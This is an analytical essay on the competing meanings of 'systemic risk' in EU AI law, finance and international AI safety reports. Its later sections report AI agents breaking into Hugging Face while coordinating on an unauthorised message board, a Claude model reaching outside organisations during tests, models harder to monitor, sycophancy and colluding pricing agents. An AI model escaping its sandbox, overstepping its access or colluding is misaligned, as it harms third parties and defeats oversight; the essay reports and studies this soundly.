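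The critics were right that the third draft left too much to companies' goodwill, and the final text partly corrects this. The problem that remains for them comes mainly from the word "specific" in the Act. If the Code had put discrimination back among the specified risks, signatories would have had to study it, but a provider that had not signed could still have argued that the law did not require this.

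### Taking discrimination through Measure 2.1

Measure 2.1 of the Code sets out how signatories identify systemic risks. Suppose a provider is about to release a model that software firms will build into recruitment tools. The provider knows that its previous model wrongly rejected qualified women three percentage points more often than qualified men.

The provider first compiles a list of risks that "could stem from the model and be systemic". Discrimination is one of the examples the provider must draw on, so leaving it out would be hard to justify. The provider must also consider research, past incidents, near misses, relevant information from the AI Office and the Act's panel of independent scientists, and what it knows about similar models, so the bias in its own previous model is clearly relevant.

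The provider then analyses the nature and sources of each risk on the list. Discrimination seems to be a systemic risk because the model has a known propensity to discriminate, many firms will use it, and all of their tools may inherit the same bias. The impact can therefore spread across the value chain. It would be hard to argue that unfair rejections do not affect the Union market, since recruitment is a commercial activity.

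Specificity gives the provider a much better way out. Suppose tests show that the new model has the same three-point margin as the old one. If the old model screened 200,000 qualified women a year, the bias caused about 6,000 additional wrongful rejections:

0.03 × 200,000 = 6,000

If the new model screens two million, the figure rises to 60,000. The harm is ten times as large, but the provider can say that the model is no more biased than its predecessor and that the increase comes from its reach, which is only a contributing characteristic. The provider can then conclude that the risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities and so is not systemic.

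Whether that conclusion is sound depends on why employers use the new model so much more. If they use it only because it is cheaper, the provider has a good case. If they use it because it can interview candidates and make decisions without supervision, which the old model could not do, its greater capabilities have increased the harm, and the AI Office could reasonably reply that the risk is specific after all.

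Two of the Code's recitals would help the AI Office. Under one, signatories identifying risks should consider how quickly people are adopting models, so a provider should not wait for the two million applications before doing so. Under the other, readers should interpret the Code in line with its purpose of assessing and reducing systemic risk. But under that same recital, readers with doubts about Appendix 1 should go back to Article 3(65), which contains the word "specific".

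If the provider decides that discrimination is not a systemic risk, the process ends for that risk, and the Code does not require the provider to write scenarios, set an acceptable level of risk or commission outside evaluations for discrimination. For cyber offence, the provider must continue the process even if it believes its model is no more useful to hackers than the last one.

Signatories have to report their processes to the AI Office, which can question a poorly justified decision about which risks count as systemic. They also have to assign clear responsibility for systemic risks within the company. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) separates four responsibilities: overseeing the risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. This separation should make it harder for a product manager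 who wants an early release to decide alone that discrimination doesn't count.

### Who signed

More than two dozen companies had signed the Code by August 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Many of the smaller signatories have no model with systemic risk, so the Safety and Security chapter makes little difference to them.

Meta refused to sign the Code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Meta has therefore not accepted the Code's list of four systemic risks and could try to defend a different list, although the Commission would probably use the Code as a benchmark.

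xAI, the company that makes Grok, signed only the Safety and Security chapter. The chapter mentions sexual images made without consent, the harm for which the Commission is investigating Grok under the DSA. But this harm is among the wider examples and not among the four specified risks. xAI could therefore try the same argument as the provider of the recruitment model, by pointing out that much simpler image tools can also undress people in photographs. That argument would fail under the DSA, which has no such requirement.

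### What the AI Office has asked about

The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. Days earlier, Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit responsible for evaluations had 36 staff. A regulation on how to carry out evaluations and fining proceedings followed on 10 August. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, it covers how providers must give the Commission access to a model, how the Commission appoints independent experts, and how companies can respond to preliminary findings.

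Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, reports that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55 in the first requests for information on 24 August. Virkkunen said in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the Commission wanted to know how companies prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies about copyright, which is a separate duty and not a systemic risk under the Code.

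These questions deal more with how companies manage risk than with particular risks. Good security and outside testing could help with any of the four risks, and monitoring could also reveal discrimination. The later questions were more specific because, over the summer, OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face and Anthropic had disclosed that one of its Claude models had gained access to three outside organisations during tests.

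On 9 October the European Commission convened its scientific panel for a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents, the difficulty of monitoring models, and AI that improves itself. The same day, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office reportedly found them insufficient. Virkkunen told the panel that the first requests covered, among other things, whether models run in environments they cannot escape.

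In November the Commission asked the two companies for more information. Uuk reports that it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and safety practices. It also asked about reports that the newest models are becoming harder to monitor.

The AI Office has concentrated on loss of control and cyber offence. No public account of its questions seems to mention discrimination, weapons or manipulation. This may reflect the summer's incidents more than the Office's long-term priorities, and the full questionnaires are not public. Still, a small team with two urgent cases is unlikely to spend much time on a company's reasons for leaving discrimination off its list of risks.

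*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report that the Commission may open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic in December 2026 or January 2027. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies. The main legal obstacle is the Act's exclusion for research, since both companies' models broke out during testing. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as failures to assess risk during internal research.

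OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the Code, in which signatories recognise that they should assess and reduce systemic risks throughout a model's life, including during development before release. The Commission can cite this against them. But a voluntary code cannot extend the Act to research that the Act excludes, so the companies could admit falling short of the Code and still deny breaking the law.

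## Systemic risk in international reports and safety research

The International AI Safety Report sorts risks into three groups by their cause. Malicious use covers people using AI to do harm, malfunctions cover AI causing harm that nobody intended, and systemic risks come from many people and organisations using AI at the same time. The EU's AI Act instead classifies risks by the capabilities behind them and the scale of the harm. An AI-assisted biological attack can therefore be a systemic risk in EU law and a malicious-use risk in the Report, even if people agree on how dangerous it is.

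### From six systemic risks to two

The Report began with the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023, where governments agreed to support it. The interim version of May 2024 already used the three groups, with much the same systemic risks as the first full edition of January 2025. In that edition, Bengio (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, lists six:

- effects on the labour market
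- the global divide in AI research and development
- market concentration and single points of failure
- harm to the environment
- loss of privacy
- copyright infringement

Bengio describes them as broader risks of widespread deployment, "beyond the risks directly posed by capabilities of individual models".

The February 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report lists only two systemic risks: effects on the labour market and risks to human autonomy. In a footnote on the EU's different usage, Bengio and colleagues define systemic risks as those that "result from widespread deployment of highly capable general-purpose AI" across society and the economy.

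The list shrank because the 2026 edition of the Report, after wide consultation, was limited to "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. Broader concerns, such as bias, privacy, copyright and the environment, were left to other bodies, including a new scientific panel at the United Nations. The shorter list doesn't mean that the experts had become less worried or had decided that loss of privacy was no longer systemic.

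### Single points of failure

The 2025 heading "market concentration and single points of failure" joins two different concerns. One is the power of a few companies to make decisions about AI that affect everyone, which is a concern even if their models work perfectly. The other is breakdown at a single point of failure, which Bengio defines as a part "whose failure disrupts the entire system". An example would be a model that banks, hospitals and government agencies all rely on.

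High costs help explain the concentration. Training the first transformer, the design behind today's language models, cost about $930 in 2017. Training Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023 cost about $191 million, which few companies can afford. Amazon, Microsoft and Google also controlled 67% of the market for cloud computing, which most other AI companies need.

A flaw in a widely used model would create common exposure, and contagion could follow because the sectors that use the model also depend on one another. If a fault stopped banks from making payments, hospitals might be unable to buy supplies even if their own software still worked. Bengio notes that researchers have no established method for predicting how such failures would spread. This concern would be familiar to a financial supervisor, but it differs from carbon emissions and copyright infringement, which appear in the same list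 and cause harm without anything breaking down.

Single points of failure are also hard to classify in a scheme that sorts risks by cause. A bug is a malfunction, but it becomes systemic only because many organisations depend on the same software. The remedies Bengio mentions, such as technical standards and audits, mostly make each model less likely to fail. They do little to reduce this shared dependence, and a second supplier would help more.

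The 2026 edition has no separate section on market concentration or single points of failure, so the systemic risk closest to the financial sense of the term is no longer on its list.

### What it takes to study a diffuse harm

Researchers who study AI and jobs often start with exposure, which measures how much of a job AI could do or assist with. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that 60% of jobs in advanced economies and 40% in emerging economies are highly exposed. High exposure does not necessarily mean harm, since a doctor who reads scans faster with AI may be as exposed as a translator who loses work to it.

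Exposure also does not show whether people use AI. More than half of working-age people use it in Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, compared with under 10% in many poorer countries. In the United States, reported use ranges from 18% in the information sector to 1.4% in construction and agriculture. Researchers rarely have such figures for individual occupations, so most studies use exposure as a stand-in.

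The next step is to find out what AI does to productivity. In most experiments in real workplaces, it raised productivity by 15% to 30%. The effect on employment then depends on how much more the employer can sell. Leaving aside changes in wages and hours,

L₁ / L₀ = (1 + g) / (1 + p)

where L₀ and L₁ are the numbers of workers before and after, p is the gain in productivity, and g is the growth in output. Suppose productivity rises by 25%. If output stays the same, the employer needs 20% fewer workers. If output also grows by 25%, the employer needs as many as before, and if it grows by 40%, the employer needs 12% more. The model works equally well in all three cases, so no test of the model could predict which of them will happen.

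The employment data published by late 2025 were mixed. National studies in Denmark and the United States found no relationship between AI and overall employment. But on one online freelancing platform, writing jobs fell by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2% within four months of ChatGPT's release. Another study found that demand for freelance writing and translation dropped sharply, while demand for machine-learning programming rose by 24%. Several studies found that employment fell among young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, but not among older workers in those occupations.

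These findings do not contradict each other. In an occupation with 10,000 junior workers and 90,000 senior ones, a 15% fall in junior employment would remove 1,500 jobs. Growth of just 1.7% in senior employment would make up for them, and the total would hardly change. A researcher who looked only at the total would miss the harm to junior workers, and one who looked only at juniors would exaggerate the effect on the whole occupation.

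The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), the UN body to which Bengio and colleagues left the broader topics, gives more recent figures in its *Preliminary Report* of July 2026. It reports a relative fall of roughly 15% in employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations, and almost no effect in Denmark. The panel takes this as evidence that the same technology has different effects under different institutions. That may be true, but the American figure covers only young workers and the Danish one apparently does not. The earlier research also found no effect in the United States as a whole, so the workers' age could explain much of the contrast.

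Companies' own explanations are not much help either. The panel warns of "AI washing", meaning false or exaggerated claims about AI, and considers this especially serious when companies blame layoffs on AI.

### From individual users to society

Autonomy is harder to study than employment. Bengio and colleagues describe it as the ability to set goals that reflect one's own values and to act on them. They report that after three months of using AI, a group of clinicians had become about 6% worse at detecting tumours without it. In a randomised experiment, 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra effort or when they already had a favourable view of AI.

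Other evidence is weaker. A study of 666 people found that heavy users of AI tools scored lower on critical thinking. But the participants assessed themselves, and people who dislike hard thinking may use AI more.

A problem that affects a very small share of users can still involve many people. OpenAI's data suggest that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of an acute mental health crisis, such as psychosis or mania. That would be seven people in a product with 10,000 users, but it was about 490,000 among the roughly 700 million weekly users ChatGPT had at the time. The figure does not show how many people ChatGPT made ill, since many may already have been unwell, and Bengio and colleagues find no clear evidence that chatbots cause any particular mental illness.

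Almost all of this evidence is about individuals, whereas a systemic risk in the societal sense should concern society as a whole. Some researchers argue that individual losses of autonomy could add up and harm political and economic institutions. Bengio and colleagues call this "highly speculative" and say that methods for detecting it are lacking. The UN panel likewise says that it is poorly understood how individual conversations with AI affect civic participation and social cohesion. No country publishes a measure of autonomy comparable to the national employment statistics that labour economists can use to check their theories.

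### The UN panel's vocabulary

The UN General Assembly established the panel in August 2025, with 40 members from all regions. The panel arranges its findings by subject, such as the economy, security, and human rights and democracy, rather than by the categories of the International AI Safety Report, even though Bengio is one of the panel's two chairs.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI does not define "systemic risk", but it uses the term for at least two quite different problems. One is sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter users and agree with them. The panel also calls sycophancy an alignment failure, meaning that the model behaves in ways that conflict with people's goals and values. One sycophantic chatbot can harm a single user, so the panel may be using "systemic" to mean that the problem affects the whole industry.

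The other problem is that several AI agents may fail to coordinate, come into conflict or collude when they interact. Here "systemic" has a more precise meaning, because the group could go wrong even if each agent passed its own tests. For instance, if two companies' pricing agents learned to keep prices high together, an engineer who examined only one of them might find nothing unusual.

AI's effects on democracy and public information would fit the societal sense of "systemic risk" well, but the panel calls them "structural risks" and "system-level changes", which are no less clear.

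In September 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a brief on the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Researchers had long said that loss of control requires a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. According to the brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), all three were present in this incident. Seven months earlier, Bengio and colleagues had written that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control.

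The panel also warns that a local failure could spread across organisations and national borders, which describes contagion. A loss of control that begins as a malfunction at one company might therefore become systemic in the financial sense if it spread to services an economy depends on. The Report groups risks by how they begin, so its categories don't show how far a failure might spread.

### A taxonomy from 86 documents

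Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, tried to find out what academics mean by systemic risks from AI. They searched three databases and found 1,781 documents, or 1,452 after removing duplicates. Three researchers independently screened the titles and abstracts and kept 112 documents, then cut these to 86 after a closer check.

The team drew 13 categories of risk from these documents: control, democracy, discrimination, economy, environment, fundamental rights, governance, harms to non-humans, information, irreversible change, power, security, and warfare. It also listed 50 sources of risk, including algorithmic monoculture, automated trading, races between developers, and people's tendency to trust machines too much.

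In their taxonomy, Uuk and colleagues quote the AI Act's definition in full and adopt it, but then interpret it as "large-scale societal risks". This interpretation leaves out the requirement that a risk be specific to high-impact capabilities. For example, one of the taxonomy's 50 sources of risk is the advertising that pays for much of the internet, and that advertising relied on much simpler AI long before ChatGPT. They acknowledge that finance uses the term differently, but they chose the Act's definition because they expected the first comprehensive law on AI to set a precedent for other countries.

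That precedent has not settled the meaning of "systemic risk", and the groups of researchers who use the term differently overlap. Carina Prunkl, the last author of the taxonomy, became one of the two lead writers of the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which rejects the EU's usage in favour of its own. Atoosa Kasirzadeh also worked on the taxonomy, was in the Report's writing group and co-wrote the paper by Hacker and colleagues on the EU's definitions.

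The taxonomy can't establish what academics mean by "systemic", because the team searched for "systemic risk" and also for phrases such as "existential risk", "catastrophic harm" and "societal impact". A paper about human extinction could therefore contribute a category of systemic risk without using the term. The search was still a reasonable way to collect large-scale dangers.

The 13 categories also differ in kind. Warfare is a type of harm, irreversibility is a property that many harms could have, and poor governance is a reason harms go unchecked. Uuk and colleagues present the taxonomy as a first version, based on a rapid review that included many documents that had not been peer reviewed. They take no position on whether any of the risks is plausible, so a category's inclusion is not evidence that the risk is real.

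The taxonomy concludes that systemic risks are usually cumulative and rarely have a single source, and compares them to climate change rather than to sudden events. This description fits discrimination and the erosion of democracy, but not a cyberattack or a biological weapon, which the taxonomy also covers. It fits few of the risks that the Code of Practice requires providers to manage.

### Gradual disempowerment

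*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that slow social change could lead to the most extreme kind of risk, because humanity could permanently lose its influence over the future without any AI system seizing power.

"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that institutions have reason to serve people because they depend on them. Governments need citizens to work, pay taxes and fight in wars. Companies need employees and customers. Culture needs people to create it and pass it on. If AI takes over these roles, institutions can neglect people and still function. People would still vote and choose what to buy, but their choices would have less force because institutions would depend on them less.

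This could happen without an economic crisis. Suppose a government raises 100 units of revenue, 60 from taxes on wages and 40 from taxes on companies. AI then reduces the revenue from wage taxes to 15 and raises the revenue from company taxes to 80. Total revenue barely changes, at 95, but workers now provide only 16% of it instead of 60%, so the government has lost much of its financial reason to worry about what happens to them.

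Changes in one area reinforce changes in another. Companies that profit from AI can use the money to influence laws, the new laws can speed up automation, and media produced by AI can make both seem normal. This reinforcement is the main reason Kulveit and colleagues call the risk systemic. As in finance, they use the word to mean that trouble spreads between connected systems. But in their account the economy need not break down, and might even grow quickly, while ordinary people lose their influence over it.

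Critics can reply that people would still own the companies and could vote to tax them more heavily. Citizens would also have their own AI advisers, which could warn them that they were losing influence. These protections could work if people used them early, but Kulveit and colleagues worry that people would have less power to use them over time, since wealth and political influence tend to move together.

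The argument plausibly explains how such a loss could happen, but there is little evidence that it will. The UN panel cites one economic scenario in which workers' share of income falls from about 60% towards zero, but only after AI has automated about 80% of tasks. Nothing in the employment data so far resembles that. Douglas and co-author David Duvenaud later joined the writing group of the 2026 International AI Safety Report, but the Report does not give gradual disempowerment its own section among the systemic risks.

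### "Systemic safety"

Safety researchers also use "systemic" to describe a kind of protection. In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), Dan Hendrycks, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues divide research on machine learning (ML) safety into four areas. Robustness helps models withstand attacks and unusual situations, monitoring detects dangers, and alignment makes models pursue the right goals. Systemic safety deals with dangers in the wider setting where people use the models.

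The two examples of systemic safety in "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" are using machine learning to defend computer networks and building forecasting tools that help leaders make better decisions. A perfectly aligned model is still dangerous if a hostile government can steal it, or if officials misjudge a crisis that involves it. The first version of the paper called this area "external safety", which is arguably clearer because the area covers everything outside the model.

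The British government adopted a similar idea. In October 2024 its AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, opened a grant programme for "systemic AI safety", meant to help society cope with AI. The government mentioned deepfakes, misinformation and cyberattacks among the dangers. The first round offered £4 million, with up to £200,000 for each of about 20 projects.

The International AI Safety Report classifies most deepfakes and cyberattacks as malicious use. The same British institute runs part of the Report's secretariat, so its staff work with both meanings of "systemic". The two meanings are compatible. If a bank trains its employees to recognise cloned voices, the threat is a malicious user, and the protection is part of the system around the AI. But a reader who assumes that systemic safety means protection against systemic risk will misunderstand one of the two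 terms. Bengio and colleagues call such measures "societal resilience", which avoids the problem.

### Harm without a culprit

The best argument for the societal sense is that some harms occur without a faulty model or a malicious user. Suppose 1,000 accountancy firms each stop hiring trainees because a reliable AI model can do the same work and costs less. Fifteen years later, the country has too few experienced accountants to check the AI's work.

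No single firm could have prevented this. A firm that kept training people would have paid the whole cost and then lost many of them to competitors. Engineers who tested the model would have found that it worked, and anyone who monitored it for abuse would have seen ordinary office work. Schwarcz compares financial risk to overgrazed common land, and this problem is similar.

Such harms are also hard to separate from the benefits of AI. Bengio and colleagues point out that labour market risks and productivity gains often come from the same applications. A safeguard that stopped a model from doing trainees' work would also remove the reason for buying it, whereas a provider can try to block cyberattacks without making its model less useful to honest customers. The remedies that Bengio and colleagues discuss therefore lie mostly outside the model, such as introducing AI more slowly, favouring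 AI that creates new tasks for workers, and collecting better data on employment. Governments often propose retraining as well, but studies of whether it works have had mixed results.

Economic forecasts support this argument too. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes a large survey in which economists and other experts forecast American productivity under different assumptions about AI progress. The median economist expected annual growth of about 1.2% by 2030, or up to 2% if AI advanced rapidly. Most of the disagreement was between experts assuming the same rate of progress, who differed mainly over how the labour market would absorb AI. Better tests of AI models would therefore leave much of the uncertainty in place.

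### A category for leftovers?

One objection to this use of "systemic risk" is that it names whatever fits nowhere else. The 2025 edition defined the category partly by what it excluded, and some of the risks it included did not fit that definition. Bengio's examples of privacy risks include a model that leaks personal data from its training set, which is a malfunction, and criminals who use AI to infer facts about their victims, which is malicious use. Much of the dispute over copyright concerns data that companies collected before anyone used their models. Kaufman and Scott looked for contagion among banks and reported finding little, but nobody could run a similar test for a category that combines carbon emissions, unemployment and copyright.

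The 2026 definition partly answers this objection by naming a cause, widespread deployment. This suggests testing whether a harm is systemic by asking if it would still occur if only one person or organisation used the model. The shortage of accountants would not occur, because other firms would still train people, and there would be no single point of failure, because only one organisation would depend on the model. But a writer whose book a company had copied for training would still have a complaint.

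The test also raises doubts about risks to autonomy, one of the two risks that remain. A lonely person who became emotionally dependent on a chatbot would suffer just as much if nobody else used one. Widespread use increases the number of such cases but doesn't change the harm in each. Risks to autonomy are systemic in the Report's sense only where the effects depend on what other people do, for example if so many officials lose the habit of checking AI that nobody notices its mistakes.

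The objection that these harms lack a common mechanism is weaker. Chains of defaults and falls in the price of a shared asset also work differently, but financial regulators group them together because a supervisor who examines banks one at a time can miss both. The societal sense of "systemic risk" groups harms that an evaluator would miss by examining models one at a time, and that is a good enough reason for the category.

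The definition sets no threshold for how widespread the deployment must be, or how many jobs must disappear, before the loss counts as systemic. The Report can leave this open because its definition places no duties on anyone. A legislator who borrowed the definition would have to set a number and decide which of the 1,000 accountancy firms, if any, had to act on it.

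## The same cases under each meaning, and the arguments that confuse them

Five cases show how much the four senses of "systemic risk" differ. The break-in at Hugging Face has happened, data-centre emissions are rising, and AI may already be reducing entry-level hiring. The other two cases, a pathogen and a failed credit model, are hypothetical.

| Is this a systemic risk? | Financial sense | DSA sense | AI Act sense | Societal sense |
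|---|---|---|---|---|
| A top model helps one attacker make a pathogen | Only if the outbreak breaks a connected system | Only if the help comes through a very large platform or search engine | Yes | No |
| Entry-level hiring falls slowly | No | No | Arguable | Yes |
| Most lenders in a country rely on one mid-sized credit model, and it fails | Yes | No | Probably not | Depends on the edition of the Report |
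| Data-centre emissions rise | No | Disputed | Disputed | Yes |
| AI agents break into Hugging Face | Not as events turned out | No | Yes, unless the research exclusion applies | No |

Every case counts as a systemic risk in at least one sense, but none clearly counts in all four. The AI Act and societal senses classify these cases in nearly opposite ways. The pathogen and the break-in are the two clearest systemic risks under the AI Act, but neither is a systemic risk in the societal sense.

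### Why the verdicts differ

The pathogen belongs to one of the four risks that every signatory of the Code of Practice must analyse. A single attacker is enough, because the Code treats disproportionate harm by a few people as a sign of systemic risk. The International AI Safety Report classes the same attack as malicious use, since it would be just as deadly if nobody else used the model. In the financial sense, the attack is an external shock. An infection that passes between people is a systemic risk in this sense only if it also stops connected institutions from working, for instance because too many bank staff are ill, even though economists borrowed the word "contagion" from disease. Under the DSA, a chatbot that helped the attacker could count as a systemic risk to public health or public security if it was part of a very large platform, but not if it was on a small website.

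The fall in hiring resembles the Report's own examples of systemic risk. It need not be systemic in the financial sense, because thousands of employers can stop taking on trainees while banks keep lending and output keeps growing. No large platform causes the decline either. The AI Act is harder to apply. A lasting loss of first jobs could count as a negative effect on "society as a whole", and it would certainly affect the market. If only the most advanced models could do a trainee's work unsupervised, the risk might also be specific to their capabilities, but that argument would fail once cheaper models could do the same work. In addition, none of the Code's four risks covers employment.

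The credit model is a simple case of common exposure, which a financial supervisor would readily recognise as systemic risk. But a model that only scores loan applications is not general-purpose, so it falls outside Article 3(65). A mid-sized language model that a supplier had adapted for lending might be general-purpose, but it would lack high-impact capabilities. The Commission could try to designate it for an "equivalent" impact, but would then have to explain how the risk was specific to high-impact capabilities that the model did not have. In the societal sense, the 2025 edition of the Report covers the case under single points of failure, but the 2026 edition refers to "highly capable" AI, which seems to exclude it.

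Hacker and colleagues argue that environmental harm is a systemic risk under both EU laws. The DSA's list omits the environment but includes public health, well-being and fundamental rights, which all depend on a habitable planet. They therefore expect platforms to reduce their own use of energy and water. This reading is possible but has no obvious limit, because almost any large economic activity affects health.

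Under the AI Act, the argument is that the most advanced models use a disproportionate amount of energy, especially "reasoning" models, which do much more computing before they answer, and that climate damage affects the market. The argument is again weakest on whether the risk is "specific" to the models' capabilities. Suppose two companies each use 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train a model, with the same chips and electricity supply. One gets a leading model and the other gets a failure that it never releases. Their training emissions are the same, because those emissions depend on the computing rather than the capabilities. A less capable model with a billion users could also cause more emissions than a highly capable one with a thousand.

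The break-in is the only case with a detailed investigation. Two staff members of the evaluator METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes agents that coordinated a hack over several days on a message board nobody had authorised. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) puts the number of agents at about 1,200, all in separate sandboxes (closed-off environments for running software).

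This case involves systemic risk in the AI Act's sense, whatever a court decides about research models, because loss of control and cyber offence are both on the Code's list. The Report would classify it as a malfunction instead, because the agents belonged to one company and their behaviour did not depend on widespread use of AI. The financial meaning is the hardest to apply. The message board linked the agents in a way that could let trouble spread, and many developers depend on Hugging Face, but no wider system is known to have broken down. In the financial sense, the case is therefore a warning of systemic risk, much as a bank's near-failure is.

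### Whether a systemic risk needs a system

The disagreement about the pathogen is only about how to classify the attack, not how dangerous it is. The credit model raises a real disagreement about whether a danger is special because of how the parts of a system depend on one another or simply because of the amount of harm.

The same split appears in the seven definitions that Hacker and colleagues collect from finance, climate research, nuclear safety and the study of complex systems. Dirk Helbing, who studies complex systems, requires failures that depend on one another and cascade through a network. Robin Bloomfield and Anne Wetherilt count a serious nuclear incident as a "systemic event", although it may damage only one plant. According to CMPF, a research centre on media pluralism, legal scholars generally define the DSA's systemic risks by scale, as those that pervasively affect society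 at large.

*Lessons from complex systems science for AI governance* argues that the AI Act more or less equates systemic risk with large-scale harm and so overlooks cascades between connected systems. But the article quotes only the middle of Article 3(65), about negative effects on health, safety and so on, and omits the condition that the risk can spread across the value chain. The Act therefore takes more account of how risks spread than the article suggests. The criticism is still partly right, because the omitted condition mostly concerns flaws that pass down from a model to the products built on it. It hardly addresses failures that spread between users, or products that make each other's errors worse.

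A simple calculation shows why structure can matter when the amount of harm is the same. Suppose 500 hospitals use scheduling software that fails on one day in a hundred. On average, five hospitals are without it on any given day:

500 × 0.01 = 5

If the hospitals use different products that fail independently, the chance that more than 20 are down on the same day is less than one in ten million, and patients can almost always go to a neighbouring hospital. If all 500 use the same product, the average is still five a day, but it comes from 99 days without trouble and one day when no hospital can schedule anything, so patients have no neighbouring hospital to turn to. Counting only the failures over a year would show no difference between the two countries.

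The case for defining systemic risk by scale is equally clear. A pathogen that killed 100,000 people would be just as terrible if every hospital and bank stayed open, so a law meant to prevent such attacks need not require proof that a system would collapse. Large scale is enough to justify legal duties, and the DSA and the AI Act can reasonably rely on it. However, a definition based on scale gives nobody a reason to look for shared dependence. The credit model is modest and may be accurate on most days, so only someone who asks how many lenders use it would see the danger.

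### A framework that tries to unite the senses

Hacker and colleagues try to combine the two ideas. They assess a risk by four criteria:

- **scale and scope:** the harm affects a large part of a system
- **collective harm:** the damage can exceed the sum of the injuries to individuals, as when people stop trusting evidence in court
- **irreversibility:** the harm may be lasting or permanent
- **complexity:** connections let the harm cascade in ways that nobody can fully predict

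They combine these criteria, which describe the harm, with their four levels, which describe where it begins. The levels run from a single widely used model to models inside institutions.

Each of the existing senses overlaps with part of this framework. Complexity comes from finance, scale is central to the EU laws, and people who study jobs and autonomy worry about collective harm. Irreversibility has less precedent. Hacker and colleagues say that definitions of systemic risk emphasise it, but none of the seven they print mentions it. It also can't be a requirement if the framework is to cover finance, because a banking panic that ended after six months, with lending back to normal, would still have been a systemic crisis.

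The framework has no rule for how many of the criteria a risk must meet. Mass fraud with cloned voices, for example, is large in scale, but the victims have no connection with one another and a bank can refund them. The fraud is systemic if one criterion is enough, but not if a risk must meet all four.

Hacker and colleagues apply their framework to discrimination, hallucinations and environmental harm, and find that all three count as systemic risks. They exclude only isolated errors, such as a chatbot getting someone's birthday wrong or falsely linking a Norwegian man to the murder of children, as ChatGPT did, so long as such cases remain exceptional. These examples are not yet a hard test of the framework, because they are all either large problems or single mistakes.

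The credit model easily fits this meaning, because it is widely used and its failure could cascade. The decline in hiring probably fits too, because a country without trainees eventually runs short of experts. The break-in resembles the coordinated failures among many agents that the second level explicitly covers, but the actual damage may have been too small to meet the criterion of scale.

The pathogen and the emissions could both meet all four of the framework's criteria, but neither fits any of its four levels. Although an epidemic spreads, kills and disrupts whole societies, the first level requires a model in wide use, and the attacker needs only one copy. Data centers produce emissions whether their models are used by a platform, by a police force or not at all. Hacker and colleagues apply the criteria to environmental harm without assigning it a level.

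Complexity should be the criterion that excludes the most cases, but they apply it loosely. They treat discrimination as interconnected because stereotypes influence jobs, housing and credit, and climate harm as interconnected because a hotter planet needs more cooling, which uses more energy. Both links are real, but ordinary road traffic would also pass this kind of test, because it harms millions of people, shapes whole cities and causes permanent injuries, and one accident can block a region's roads. A stricter test would require a path by which one failure causes or coincides with others, and some estimate of how far the failures would spread.

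Their best defence is that exclusions can be made outside the definition. They want the AI Act to define systemic risk broadly and then choose, as a separate step, which models carry the duties in Article 55. That choice could be based on compute, benchmark results, release date or the size of the provider. Separating these steps is sensible and would remove much of the confusion in the current text. The framework then works as a checklist of questions to ask about a risk, but it cannot be used to determine whether a particular risk is systemic until someone decides how much each answer counts.

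### From job losses to a provider's duty

An argument can have true premises and still fail because a term changes meaning between them. Suppose someone argues that international scientists class job losses from AI as a systemic risk, that Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of certain models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, and that these providers must therefore assess and mitigate job losses. The two premises use "systemic risk" in different senses, so the conclusion does not follow.

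The meaning of "systemic risk" shifts in the second premise. The scientists use the societal sense, and Article 55 uses the definition in Article 3(65). The conclusion may still be right, since job losses could perhaps meet that definition, but somebody has to show that they do. A provider could make the reverse mistake by noting that the Report lists biological attacks under malicious use and concluding that they are not a systemic risk it has to manage, which would be plainly wrong in law.

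*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) comes close to the first version of the argument. It introduces its subject with systemic risks "ranging from labour market impacts to privacy risks and environmental concerns", citing the interim edition of the Report. The next paragraph opens with "Recognising these challenges" and describes how the EU passed the AI Act, with its definition of systemic risk. A reader would naturally assume that the Act covers the risks in the previous paragraph. The paper shifts from one meaning to the other, but it does not claim that providers have a duty to protect jobs.

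### From a small training run to no systemic risk

Suppose a supplier tells its customers that its model has no systemic risk because training it took 5 × 10^24 FLOP, half the AI Act's threshold. This argument contains two mistakes.

The first argument is illogical because the Act presumes nothing about a model below the threshold, and the Commission can still designate such a model as having systemic risk. Similarly, a driver under the legal alcohol limit may still be too tired to drive safely.

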